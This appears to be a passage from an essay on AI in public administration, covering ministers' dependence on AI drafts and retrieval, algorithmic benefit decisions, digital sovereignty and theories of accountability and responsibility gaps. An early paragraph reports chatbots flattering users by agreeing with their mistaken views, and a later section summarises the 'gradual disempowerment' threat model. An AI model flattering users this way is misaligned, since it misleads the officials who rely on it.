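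Niu takes three mechanisms from imperial China, where emperors had the final word but could not read every report from such a large territory. The first, which Niu calls a verification gap, comes from the Qin court. The chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials, some of whom agreed that it was a horse. Zhao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The emperor could see the animal for himself, but afterward no official would tell him when the chancellor was wrong.

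The modern counterpart is flattery by chatbots. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favours answers that people like. Niu cites research showing that models will agree with a user's mistaken opinion. A minister who asks whether her plan to recover overpayments is sound may therefore get a confident yes. The comparison with Zhao is loose, because he was testing whether officials would obey him, and a chatbot can mislead a minister without any such aim. She can guard against this by putting the opposite view to the chatbot and seeing whether it agrees with that too.

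The second mechanism, routing capture, comes from the Tang dynasty. After a rebellion, emperors began sending military orders through palace eunuchs because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained control over which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision, even though nobody had forged anything.

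Software that searches an archive for a language model can have the same effect. It typically converts the question and each document into a list of numbers, measures how closely the lists match, and passes only the best few matches to the model. Suppose the benefits minister asks for a summary of complaints about fraud checks, and the software passes on 20 of the office's 3,000 letters. The part-time worker wrote about her pay days and never used the word "fraud", so her letter ranks 400th. Even if the summary describes the 20 letters accurately, the minister will not learn what was in the other 2,980.

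The third mechanism is default bias. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to take all executive power himself, which left him with more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries came to attach a draft reply to each document for the emperor to approve in red ink. Rejecting a draft meant working through the problem from the beginning, so the emperor usually approved it.

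A language model's drafts have the same advantage, and their fluency can hide mistakes. Niu cites *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which an American lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu treats this as a structural failure, but the lawyer could have looked up each precedent. The case shows that signing an unchecked draft is tempting, which is a weaker claim than Niu's.

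Civil servants filtered documents and drafted letters for ministers long before computers. Niu accepts this, and says the question was always whether the ruler could check what reached him. Software produces drafts so easily that ministers can have more to approve but no more time to review it. Every department may also use the same supplier's ranking method. But Coglianese argues that software may be a more faithful agent than an official, and a minister can repeat a search in different words, which an emperor could not do when he relied on a eunuch for information.

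Niu's main remedy is to have the software attach to each important file a list of the documents it found and left out, with a reason for each. Niu would also require pauses before high-stakes approvals, a written case against each recommendation, and safety staff independent of the people trying to improve the system's scores. Niu accepts that all of this would slow the work down. But a minister too busy to read the documents may also ignore the list of excluded ones.

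### A virtual minister and a drafting office

Albania is one of two governments that have announced a public role for AI in preparing official decisions. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual assistant called Diella as his minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people use the government's online services. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so the title did not move legal responsibility to the software. Whether practical control moves depends on who sets the criteria for comparing bids and how often officials depart from the result.

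In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to track how laws work in practice and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster, though people would still enact the laws. The rulers may gain control over legislation if the time saved comes from finding and comparing old statutes, but they will lose some if it comes from reading drafts less carefully. Emirati citizens already had little control over federal legislation, so any loss would fall mainly on the rulers.

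### Do quiet governments make fewer mistakes?

If administrations absorb errors before anyone outside notices, better administration could reduce public scandals without reducing errors. Niu looks for signs of this in ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu takes the record of failures from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage and other public sources, and measures digital administration with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores the range and sophistication of a government's online services from 0 to 1.

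The main model compares each country with itself over time:

chance of a recorded incident = country's own baseline + *β* × last year's online service score + yearly trend + controls.

The controls include income per head, urbanisation and high-technology exports. A negative *β* means recorded incidents became less likely after a country's online services improved. Niu also tests whether education and skills, measured by the UN's Human Capital Index, are associated with growth in the AI workforce.

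| Outcome | Measure of the state, one year earlier | Coefficient (standard error) | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of AI workforce (log) | Human Capital Index | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, linear model | Online Service Index | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, conditional logit | Online Service Index | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Incident rate once an incident is recorded | Online Service Index | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |

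In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in the online service score goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database records any incident that year. The estimate is about twice its standard error and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The conditional logit estimate is significant at that level, but it rests on only six countries, because the method excludes those with an incident in every year or in none. In years with at least one incident, the score does not predict how many the database records.

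The result could mean that governments make fewer serious errors or that a smaller share of those errors becomes public. Suppose a government makes 20 serious errors a year and each has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the press, so that two become public on average. That average falls to one if better software halves the number of errors. It also falls to one if the number of errors stays the same but better complaint handling halves each error's chance of reaching the press. Niu acknowledges that one cannot tell these cases apart by counting public failures.

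Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe", but even that may overstate its strength. The UN publishes its index every two years, so an annual panel has to fill in the missing years somehow. The incident database also covers private companies, and it is unclear why better online tax forms would make a self-driving car crash less likely to be reported in the news. The last model is supposed to cover only years with an incident, yet it has the same 80 observations as the model that includes years without one. Niu refers to "state capacity" in general in the abstract, but compared only the online service score with recorded incidents.

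Niu also points to Robodebt in Australia and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which harm built up for years in highly digitised states before the public understood it. These cases show that serious failures can go unnoticed, but not how often this happens, because a list of exposed scandals leaves out governments that had no scandal because little had gone wrong. A better test would have auditors recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody complained about, and compare the error rate with the number of publicly known failures.

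### When the agency cannot explain its own system

A state may also hand a supplier the capacity to govern. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas changed the way it allocated home care to disabled people. Nurses used to assess each person and set the weekly hours. In 2016 the state's human services department replaced their judgment with an algorithm, hoping to save money. The algorithm recorded that a foot amputee had no foot problems, which counted towards less care. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued on behalf of residents whose hours had fallen by an average of 43 per cent.

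Department officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. A nonprofit body had licensed the algorithm to the state, and a separate vendor had turned it into working software. In court, De Liban asked the algorithm's author to work through one woman's case by hand, and the author found a mistake. A federal judge barred the department from automating these decisions until it could explain them. The department kept using the algorithm, and a state judge later ordered it to stop.

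The system was complicated but understandable. De Liban had found many of its faults by comparing the code and the handbook with the cases of more than 150 clients. The department could legally have done the same before it cut anyone's care, but it lacked staff with the knowledge. Its loss of control therefore resulted from how it had bought and staffed the system, which is easier to fix than a formula nobody can follow.

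Buying software can also change policy without the usual procedure. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Calo and Citron report that Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through this process. The system denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to state law. A programmer who misreads a statute can create a policy that no official wanted, and it applies to everybody until someone notices the error.

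Trade secrecy makes such mistakes harder for the agency to notice. If the vendor keeps the formula secret, the agency's own staff cannot test a change to it or give the formula to a competitor when the contract ends. Once the nurses have left and nobody remembers how they set the hours, cancelling the contract would leave the agency with no way to decide. The vendor can then raise its price or drop a feature, and the agency has little choice but to accept.

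Calo and Citron think this undermines the case for having agencies. Legislatures delegate decisions to agencies because they have expertise and can respond flexibly, and an agency that buys a system it does not understand gives up both. If expertise no longer matters, they ask, why wouldn't Congress hire the software company itself? One answer is that an agency can still be sued, questioned and reorganised, as Arkansas found.

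Their examples come mostly from American states. A 2020 survey of federal agencies that they cite found that 53 per cent of AI applications came from the agencies' own staff, so dependence on vendors is not universal. But an agency that could write its own fraud detector in 2020 would struggle to train a leading language model now, and is more likely to rent one.

### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty extends this concern from one contract to a whole country. In *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes it as control over data, software, standards, services, hardware and infrastructure. By control he means the ability to influence something and to check and correct it when it deviates. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and states can share or transfer it. A state that rents foreign servers but can move its data elsewhere within a week has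 more control than one that would need five years.

Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, find that people use the term in claims about states, national economies and individual users. A government may want secure networks, a domestic cloud industry or citizens who understand what happens to their data, and progress on one may do nothing for the others. They add that such claims usually express aspirations rather than describe existing arrangements. *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* notes that the term's vagueness is part of its appeal, because politicians of every party can attach their own priorities to it.

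In 2020, Britain tried to build a centralised contact-tracing app without the interface that Apple and Google had designed, failed, and gave up in June. Germany and Italy had already switched to the companies' approach. Floridi quotes an Apple executive who said the two companies could disable the system region by region when it was no longer needed. Health ministers still decided whether to have an app, but they did not control whether it would keep running. France rejected the companies' terms and built its own app, so the dependence was partly a choice, and most governments accepted it to get a working app.

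Foreign law can remove a state's control even when the supplier behaves well. A company has to obey the courts and government of its home country, and no contract with a foreign benefits office can cancel that duty. If an American company holds claimants' records, the office cannot promise them that American authorities will never obtain those records. In July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States over a similar concern, because American law gave too few safeguards against surveillance. Sanctions could act more abruptly by forcing a supplier to cut off a government altogether.

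### Building it at home

In an opinion article for the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, Earl Joseph and Stanley Moloto contrast African governments with the Indian state of Kerala, which tries to keep the expertise in-house. They say that African departments short of money buy finished products from foreign vendors and often lack the skills to audit them. When someone questions a decision, they say, the official defers to the system's output and the vendor invokes its intellectual property.

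Kerala had similar trouble, according to research by Ashwin Varghese reported in the article. Software from outside companies did not match how its offices worked, which disrupted welfare payments. The state responded by building technical capacity within the civil service and using free, open-source software. It trained police officers and administrators to program their own tools, which the article says preserved their discretion and legal responsibility.

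Kerala is a promising example, but the evidence is thin. The article compares one Indian state with a whole continent and gives no figures on wrongful refusals or successful appeals before and after the change. A department can also misunderstand software that its own staff wrote, especially after they leave. Still, Kerala's experience suggests that a government can gain control without writing all its software itself, because open-source code lets its staff read and change what other people wrote.

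European governments have mostly pursued larger projects. France and Germany announced Gaia-X in 2019 to link smaller European cloud companies through a shared standard, as an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics quoted by Pohle and Thiel called it overambitious and doubted it could compete. Deutsche Telekom's earlier proposal to keep internet traffic within Europe failed for lack of political support. Floridi would give the EU much of the control, as the euro countries did with money, because single states are too small to face the largest companies. A national parliament would then depend less on a foreign vendor but have to share control with other member states.

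*Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the EU's position as a set of trade-offs, in an AI race where corporate investment and government support appear to reinforce each other. A benefits office, for example, may have to choose between a foreign system and a domestic one that it can inspect but that wrongly flags twice as many people. The domestic system is worse for claimants unless the office uses its access to fix the errors.

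### Sovereign over whom?

People who want protection from competition can also invoke sovereignty. Pohle and Thiel report that American officials and companies often dismiss digital sovereignty policies as "digital protectionism". A rule that data must stay in the country may shield citizens from foreign spies, but it may also bring business to local internet companies and give the country's own police easier access to the data. Supporters seldom mention those motives. Floridi, who favours digital sovereignty, warns against "digital statism", meaning closed national markets and state-backed champions. But a bad motive for a policy does not remove the dependence it addresses. Voters can ask whether a proposed rule would let the agency inspect, change or replace its software, and be suspicious if it would only change which company gets paid.

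The more serious objection is that a state with full control of its systems can use them against its own people. China was the first country to develop a doctrine of sovereignty over the internet, and Russia and others adapted it. Pohle and Thiel warn that strengthening digital sovereignty often means building "infrastructures of control and (possible) manipulation". Joseph and Moloto, who want African states to depend less on vendors, also cite research on biometric tracking in Zimbabwe. Even Kerala's programme is partly about policing, which *E-Governance and Smart Policing in Kerala, India* (Varghese, 2024) describes as a key part of the state's plans for algorithmic services.

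A state's dependence on private companies can protect its citizens. Apple and Google restricted what data governments could collect through contact-tracing apps, and France built its own app because it found those limits too tight. A citizen who feared surveillance might have preferred the companies' terms to the government's. But she could not vote the companies out, and they could have changed the terms without asking her.

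### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, as people slowly lose influence over the systems that run society. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of that work, a government can raise money and enforce its orders with less cooperation from the public. Even if elections continued, citizens would then have less power to influence the government by withholding their cooperation.

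Each agency or company that replaces people with machines may have a good reason to, and one that holds back may fall behind its rivals, so the argument doesn't depend on a hostile machine or a sudden breakthrough. Similarly, in Niu's account, rulers accept dependence because they have too much to read. Niu's minister could regain control by insisting on better records, but Kulveit and colleagues think preventing the larger loss would take international coordination, extensive regulation and new fundamental research.

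*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because institutions that stop serving people may also stop working well enough to sustain the technology, and people who are losing power may notice and resist. In Arkansas, the algorithm did obvious harm, its victims found a lawyer, and the courts stopped it.

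Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the correction came from people who did not depend on the algorithm. De Liban read the code himself, and the judge heard the algorithm's author cross-examined. If legal aid offices, courts and newspapers came to rely on the same few AI systems as the agencies they check, an error those systems shared might go unchallenged. The disagreement is largely about whether enough institutions will still be able to judge for themselves. No one has yet measured that for a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues call for more data.

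## What does accountability require, and how do automated systems interrupt it?

The Arkansas residents won because courts could make the state explain its home-care algorithm, test the explanation and order the department to stop using the algorithm. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, breaks accountability into much the same steps in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007).

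### An actor, a forum and three stages

Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of "accountability deficits". He thought the word "accountability" had become so loose and flattering that it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He therefore kept to the narrow definition introduced earlier, a relation between an actor and a forum. Such an account has three stages: information, debate and consequences.

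A press release fails this test because the agency chooses what to put in it and no particular body gets to ask questions. Consequences need only be possible, so a parliament that questions a minister closely and then approves of what she did has still held her to account. Consequences may also come from outside the forum. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish an agency, but a critical report may lead parliament to pressure the minister. Sometimes the actor explains itself and no debate follows. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the debate as something that "may ensue" after the explanation.

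The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping, and subjects once had to account to their rulers. In 1085 William I of England required landholders to declare what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. A benefits office still holds its claimants to account in this older sense. The part-time worker whose two pay days fell in one month has to report her income and answer questions about it, and she loses her payment if the office isn't satisfied. In her case, she lost the payment before the office questioned her. It is much less clear whether the office is equally accountable to her.

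### Openness, liability and blame

Transparency helps a forum scrutinise decisions, but Bovens does not count it as accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. The benefits office could publish its formula, its cut-off of 80 and its error rates, and still never have to defend them to a tribunal or an auditor. He also separates accountability, which comes after a decision, from consultation beforehand. In practice, accountability can still affect the decision itself, since officials who expect to face awkward questions may choose more carefully.

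Legal liability is a duty to compensate or to accept a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse liability with responsibility as a whole. Suppose the vendor pays the part-time worker £2,000 to drop her claim and keep the terms secret. The vendor has settled its liability, but nobody has explained anything to her.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, drawing on Joel Feinberg, treats people as blameworthy when they cause harm through a faulty action. Bovens's definition of accountability does not mention fault, and an auditor may question a well-run office as thoroughly as a bad one. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone who is to blame for a harm should almost always have to answer for it, and that the person harmed should almost always have a place in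 the forum. But people who are not to blame may also have to answer, because of the office they hold or because they can explain what happened.

### The stopped payment

The part-time worker writes to ask why her money has stopped. The caseworker can tell her that her score was above 80 but not what raised it, because the on-screen summary did not show the reason and the contract may let the vendor keep its formula secret. The account has failed at the information stage, even though everyone who replied was honest.

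Accountability can also fail because nobody kept the evidence. Imagine that the vendor refits the formula every three months and overwrites the old version. By the time her appeal reaches a hearing, no one can recalculate the score. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a core problem of the field as getting systems to produce, preserve and present evidence that they behaved properly. The benefits office would need to keep the version of the formula in use that month, the data it received, the cut-off then in force and a copy of what the caseworker saw. The report, which grew out of a 2024 meeting of 78 researchers, officials and industry staff, adds that many organisations practise "symbolic compliance", in which their practices don't match their public claims or their audit reports. A forum may therefore receive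 plenty of well-presented but incorrect information.

Even good information is of little use unless someone can question it and someone can answer. A tribunal member might ask why a jump in monthly income should count as a sign of overpayment. The caseworker does not know, and the developer who could answer is not a party to the case.

Opacity makes only some questions hard to answer, however. "Why did she score above 80?" is a request for an explanation, and there may be none that a person can follow. "Why do you stop payments before asking to see pay slips?" is a request for a justification, and the head of the agency or the minister can answer it without knowing anything about the formula. An agency that cites complexity in response to both questions is using a real difficulty with the software to avoid defending a policy that people chose.

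If the tribunal finds for the part-time worker, the office restores her payment, but the flaw remains for everyone else, as Huq warned of individual review. Appeals may not even reveal the flaw, because so few people bring them. Of the 6,500 claimants the software flagged, 4,900 owed nothing. If caseworkers confirmed every flag, 2 per cent of those 4,900 appealed and all of them won, the office would lose 98 cases. That would look like an error rate of 1.5 per cent of all flags, when the true rate is about 75 per cent. A manager who saw only the appeals would have no reason to change the cut-off.

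Other forums might catch what the tribunal misses, but they want different information and apply different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Public bodies answer to voters and parliaments, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and groups that speak for the people they serve. An auditor may ask whether the software recovers more than it costs, while a privacy regulator asks whether the office held the data lawfully. The office could satisfy both without anyone asking whether 80 was a sensible number.

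### Who has to answer?

A forum must first work out whom to question. When many people contributed to an outcome, it is difficult to find who is responsible. This is called the problem of many hands, and it is much older than software. Committees draft policies, other committees amend them, and the people who had the idea have often moved on before anyone can see that it has failed. Bovens describes the result as an interplay between "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

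He sets out four strategies that forums can use. Applied to the benefits office, they look like this:

| Strategy | Who answers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The agency as a body | The people who made the choices may never have to explain them |
| Hierarchical | The minister, who then questions the officials below her | She may take the blame for a cut-off she had never heard of |
| Collective | Any member of staff, for the whole outcome | A filing clerk is as exposed as the official who set the cut-off |
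| Individual | Each person, for his or her own contribution | Somebody has to reconstruct every contribution |

Courts often use the corporate strategy because it means they don't have to identify the individuals responsible. Parliaments usually use the hierarchical strategy. Bovens considers the individual strategy the fairest when a forum is imposing punishment, because it matches the penalty to what each person did. He thinks the collective strategy suits only small bodies such as cabinets.

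All of these strategies work best when the people involved belong to one organisation. The vendor's engineers do not work for the agency and no minister can give them orders, so the corporate strategy can hold the agency accountable but not the firm that built the formula. A forum's power to question the engineers may depend on a clause in a purchasing contract that was not written for that purpose.

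### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that harms for which nobody accepted responsibility would become more common in computerised societies. She identified four barriers to accountability, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, reconsidered them for machine learning in 2022.

One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands, which software makes worse by involving more people. One group decides what the system should predict, others choose the data, others pick a type of model and compare versions, and others monitor how it performs in use. Developers also build on general-purpose models trained by large companies, so a benefits formula may contain parts made by people who know nothing about the benefits office. An unfair pattern might enter with the data and grow when someone selects the final version. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such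 harms as a technical problem that people can solve. Software even makes tracing easier in one respect, because programmers routinely use tools that record who changed which line and when, in more detail than most committees' minutes.

Nissenbaum's next barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. If every large program contains mistakes, a mistake seems to be nobody's fault. Machine learning strengthens this excuse because a statistical system will get some cases wrong even if its programmers made no mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with a tested accuracy of 94 per cent. If it performs as promised, its makers can describe each missed tumour as part of the expected 6 per cent. If it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug. If a questioner rejects one of these answers, they can switch to the other.

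The benefits vendor could make the same argument. Its software wrongly flags 5 per cent of people who owe nothing, and the part-time worker was one of them. Every available formula would have wrongly flagged someone. But people decided that 5 per cent was acceptable and that a flag could lead straight to a stopped payment. They could have chosen a higher cut-off or a slower procedure, so the fact that some errors were unavoidable does not excuse those choices.

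The third barrier is blaming the computer. Software now does work that a responsible official used to do, so when something goes wrong, people may blame the software and look no further. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, when the bullet caused the injury but had no intentions. Cooper and colleagues object for a similar reason to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", which implies that the software is what must be held accountable and takes attention away from its owners. They also describe how Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk tool, responded when critics accused the tool of bias. The company pointed out that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible and that its tool met one of them. Everyone faces that mathematical constraint, but Northpointe was still responsible for choosing which definition to use.

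The last barrier, ownership without liability, is the practice of claiming strong property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. A vendor can refuse an audit because its formula is a trade secret, and use its terms of service to reject liability for the results. It can also blame the user. Cooper and colleagues cite Tesla, whose drivers have taken the blame for accidents involving its Autopilot feature.

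They attribute these barriers to the way firms make and sell software and to the awe that surrounds it, not to any essential property of software. As evidence that people can lower the barriers, they cite research on algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists could have dismissed discriminatory results as a bug or an unavoidable effect of biased data, but many instead set out to build methods to correct them. This is a fair example of professional expectations changing, though a published method does not oblige any vendor to use it.

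### From the caseworker to the designer

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argue that when software replaces officials, discretion moves to the people who design the system. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials who deal with the public have ample discretion over individual cases. By 2002, those officials had disappeared from some large agencies, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Bovens and Zouridis call such an agency a system-level bureaucracy.

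When a caseworker decides whether the vague phrase "living together" applies to a couple, her supervisor understands her job and the couple can appeal. The designer of an automated system decides what the phrase means for every couple, but the designer's superiors may see that choice as a technical detail.

Bovens and Zouridis thought that information technology had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law, but they also asked what would control the discretion of the new system-level officials and how their agencies could guarantee fairness in difficult cases. Colorado's experience with its benefits software suggests that the technology can implement the wrong law just as thoroughly. A later chapter by Zouridis et al. returns to the subject with two more case studies.

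Shifting discretion from caseworkers to system designers has some benefits. Huq's point that a central tool is easier to correct than the habits of hundreds of staff holds for courts as well as agencies. But tribunals, supervisors and complaint forms are still set up to check caseworkers, who have less and less to decide.

### The nearest human

That mismatch can be unfair to the person at the counter. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and press coverage of them, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over the system's actions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises a moral crumple zone as protecting the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

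One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious mistakes that stalled the plane. But an account that stops at "pilot error" leaves out that automation had done most of the flying for years, and that the pilots had to take over just when the sensors had failed.

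The caseworker in the benefits office is in a similar position. When a newspaper reports the part-time worker's unpaid rent, the agency can say that a trained member of staff reviewed the flag and confirmed it. Whether it would be fair to blame her depends on how much control she had. If she had four minutes, a one-line summary and a manager who queried every flag she dismissed, she had very little. If the pay slips were attached to the file and she didn't open them, she had more, and "crumple zone" would be the wrong description. A forum can use the concept to check how much control the person named on the letter had before deciding whether to blame them.

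Blame can also shift from the human to the tool, as Albright argued of Kentucky's bail judges. An official who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong cannot blame it. Officials who know this have a reason to confirm doubtful flags, whether or not the flags are correct.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Elish is concerned with cases where the wrong person is blamed. Some philosophers think that in certain cases no one meets the conditions for being blamed, even though blame for the harm seems fitting. Such a case is called a responsibility gap, a term from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

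He starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. If a machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers for the damage. If it works as specified, the operator does, because the manual told her what to expect and so gave her control. Someone who burns down his house with a properly made candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down for machines that go on learning while people use them:

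1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules of behaviour as they operate, so that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can, even in principle, predict or control everything they do.
3. Therefore, when such behaviour causes harm, it is unjust to hold either of them responsible.

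He adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, and that the gap will therefore widen.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible figure. But the system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors, and nobody chose this one. Matthias does not think statistics help, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform nearly perfectly gives no guarantee about the lift in question.

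The benefits software fits Matthias's description only in part. Its formula stays the same between updates, and the office can run it on as many test cases as it likes before relying on it. Matthias accepts that people can test a trained neural network this way, although they cannot read off what it has learned. His argument is stronger for systems that adapt while in use. If the office could have tested a system but did not, it cannot defend itself by saying that it did not foresee what the system would do.

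Matthias also says that, for his purposes, he will usually not separate moral from legal responsibility. This makes his conclusion look more sweeping than it is. A legislature can make a manufacturer pay for damage it could not have foreseen, and many legal systems already do this for some products. His premises about control and foresight concern what would make blame just, so they don't show that nobody can owe compensation.

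### Sparrow on weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He asked who might be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime. The programmers could not foresee what it would decide, and may have warned the army of the risk. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Sparrow thinks the weapon itself cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and nobody could punish a weapon that cannot suffer.

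Sparrow drew a stronger conclusion than Matthias did. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, because killing people without anyone being responsible fails to respect them. On this view, if nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, using one is wrong, however accurate it is.

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it concerns the officer. Someone who orders an artillery barrage also doesn't choose which people the shells will hit, but is responsible for ordering it in a place where civilians live. Sparrow would reply that a shell makes no choices, and that the more a weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to treat its decisions as the officer's. That may be right about the particular killing, but the officer would still have to answer for sending out a weapon whose decisions he could not predict.

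### Answering for the decision to deploy

The same reply works for civilian systems, and Matthias partly makes it himself. In a footnote, he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it failed to advertise the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but for an institution it is close to the main point. A dog owner who knows his dog bites has enough foresight to keep it on a lead, even if he can't predict whom it will bite. Similarly, the benefits office could not have predicted that the software would flag this worker in this month, but it had enough foresight to take precautions because its own test figures showed that about 4,900 people who owed nothing would be flagged.

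Two philosophers object more broadly to the idea that automated systems create responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility is flexible and takes several forms. People can ask someone to answer for an outcome even when it doesn't reflect that person's character. He thinks these practices can extend to new technologies, possibly including the machines themselves. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would matter. He concludes that the usual worries, about bad consequences and about the rules of just war, are weaker than they appear.

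Tigard's argument is persuasive on answerability, but it does not fully answer Matthias, who could agree that somebody should give an explanation and still deny that anybody deserves blame. They disagree partly about what the word "responsibility" covers. Königs asks a more useful question, because answering it requires a comparison with ordinary accidents. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. If a benefits office tested its software thoroughly, watched it closely and still harmed somebody in a way no one could have expected, the harm seems to be the same kind of accident.

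Automation can leave no one to blame for a harm that used to have a culprit. A caseworker who carelessly stopped a payment could be blamed for it. If software replaces her and wrongly stops a payment, the agency may have been careful in adopting it, and the software cannot be careless in the sense that deserves blame. It is hard to say how often this happens, because agencies that automate have frequently skipped the testing that would clear them of blame.

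### Can an organisation be responsible?

If no individual had enough control, perhaps the organisation did. Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that organisations and AI systems raise similar problems because both can pursue goals and affect the world without being human. People have learned to treat companies and agencies as responsible in their own right, and List thinks they could do something similar for AI systems that can respond to moral considerations.

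Cases that List and the philosopher Philip Pettit made familiar show why an organisation's decision is sometimes more than the sum of its members' decisions. Suppose the law lets a panel of three officials stop a payment only if the claimant's income rose and she has no good explanation. Anna thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the claimant's income rose but accepts her explanation. Carla rejects the explanation but thinks the claimant's income never rose. If the panel votes on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and the payment stops, even though only Anna thinks it should. Ben and Carla can truthfully say they were against stopping it, but the panel as a body still made that decision.

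A benefits agency can answer for its decisions as a body because it can receive complaints, compare them with its purposes and change the cut-off. Today's scoring software can do none of this, so for now List's argument supports holding the agency responsible rather than the software. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents or an arrangement makes someone else liable.

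Organisations are hard to prosecute and punish, however. A fine on a benefits office comes out of the budget that pays claimants. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies some immunity from criminal prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government. Holding the organisation responsible can also shield individuals who are at fault. If the official who set the cut-off had read a warning about four-weekly pay and ignored it, he deserves blame himself, and a statement that "the agency has learned lessons" would protect him from it.

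### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher, who worried that algocracy would shut people out of public decisions, views some responsibility gaps more favorably in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. The doctor who chooses may feel guilty for the rest of her life, and relatives may blame her, though she did nothing wrong. Danaher argues that delegating some of these choices to machines could spare people that burden, and that the resulting responsibility gap may be worth having.

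People already use lotteries for a similar purpose, and few would say that a fair draw leaves a troubling gap in accountability. But a lottery is easy to understand, and everybody can see that it isn't meant to find the right answer. A score does seem meant to find the right answer, and the patient ranked second may want to know why.

Danaher's argument also depends on the choice being tragic, and officials have an interest in describing their choices that way. If the benefits office has one emergency grant left and two equally desperate families, its choice may be tragic, but somebody decided how many grants there would be. The part-time worker's case was never tragic, because checking her pay slips would have settled it without harming anyone. An institution that wants to shift the burden of a choice to a machine should first have to show a forum that no better option was available.

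### Owing an answer without deserving blame

The part-time worker's payment could have stopped even if everyone involved had behaved well. The vendor could have tested the formula on four-weekly pay, the agency could have given caseworkers time to check, and the caseworker could have called the employer. If the employer's payroll clerk had then misread the screen and confirmed that the worker's income had doubled, the payment would still have stopped. The clerk would have made at most a small mistake, and nobody in the agency would deserve blame.

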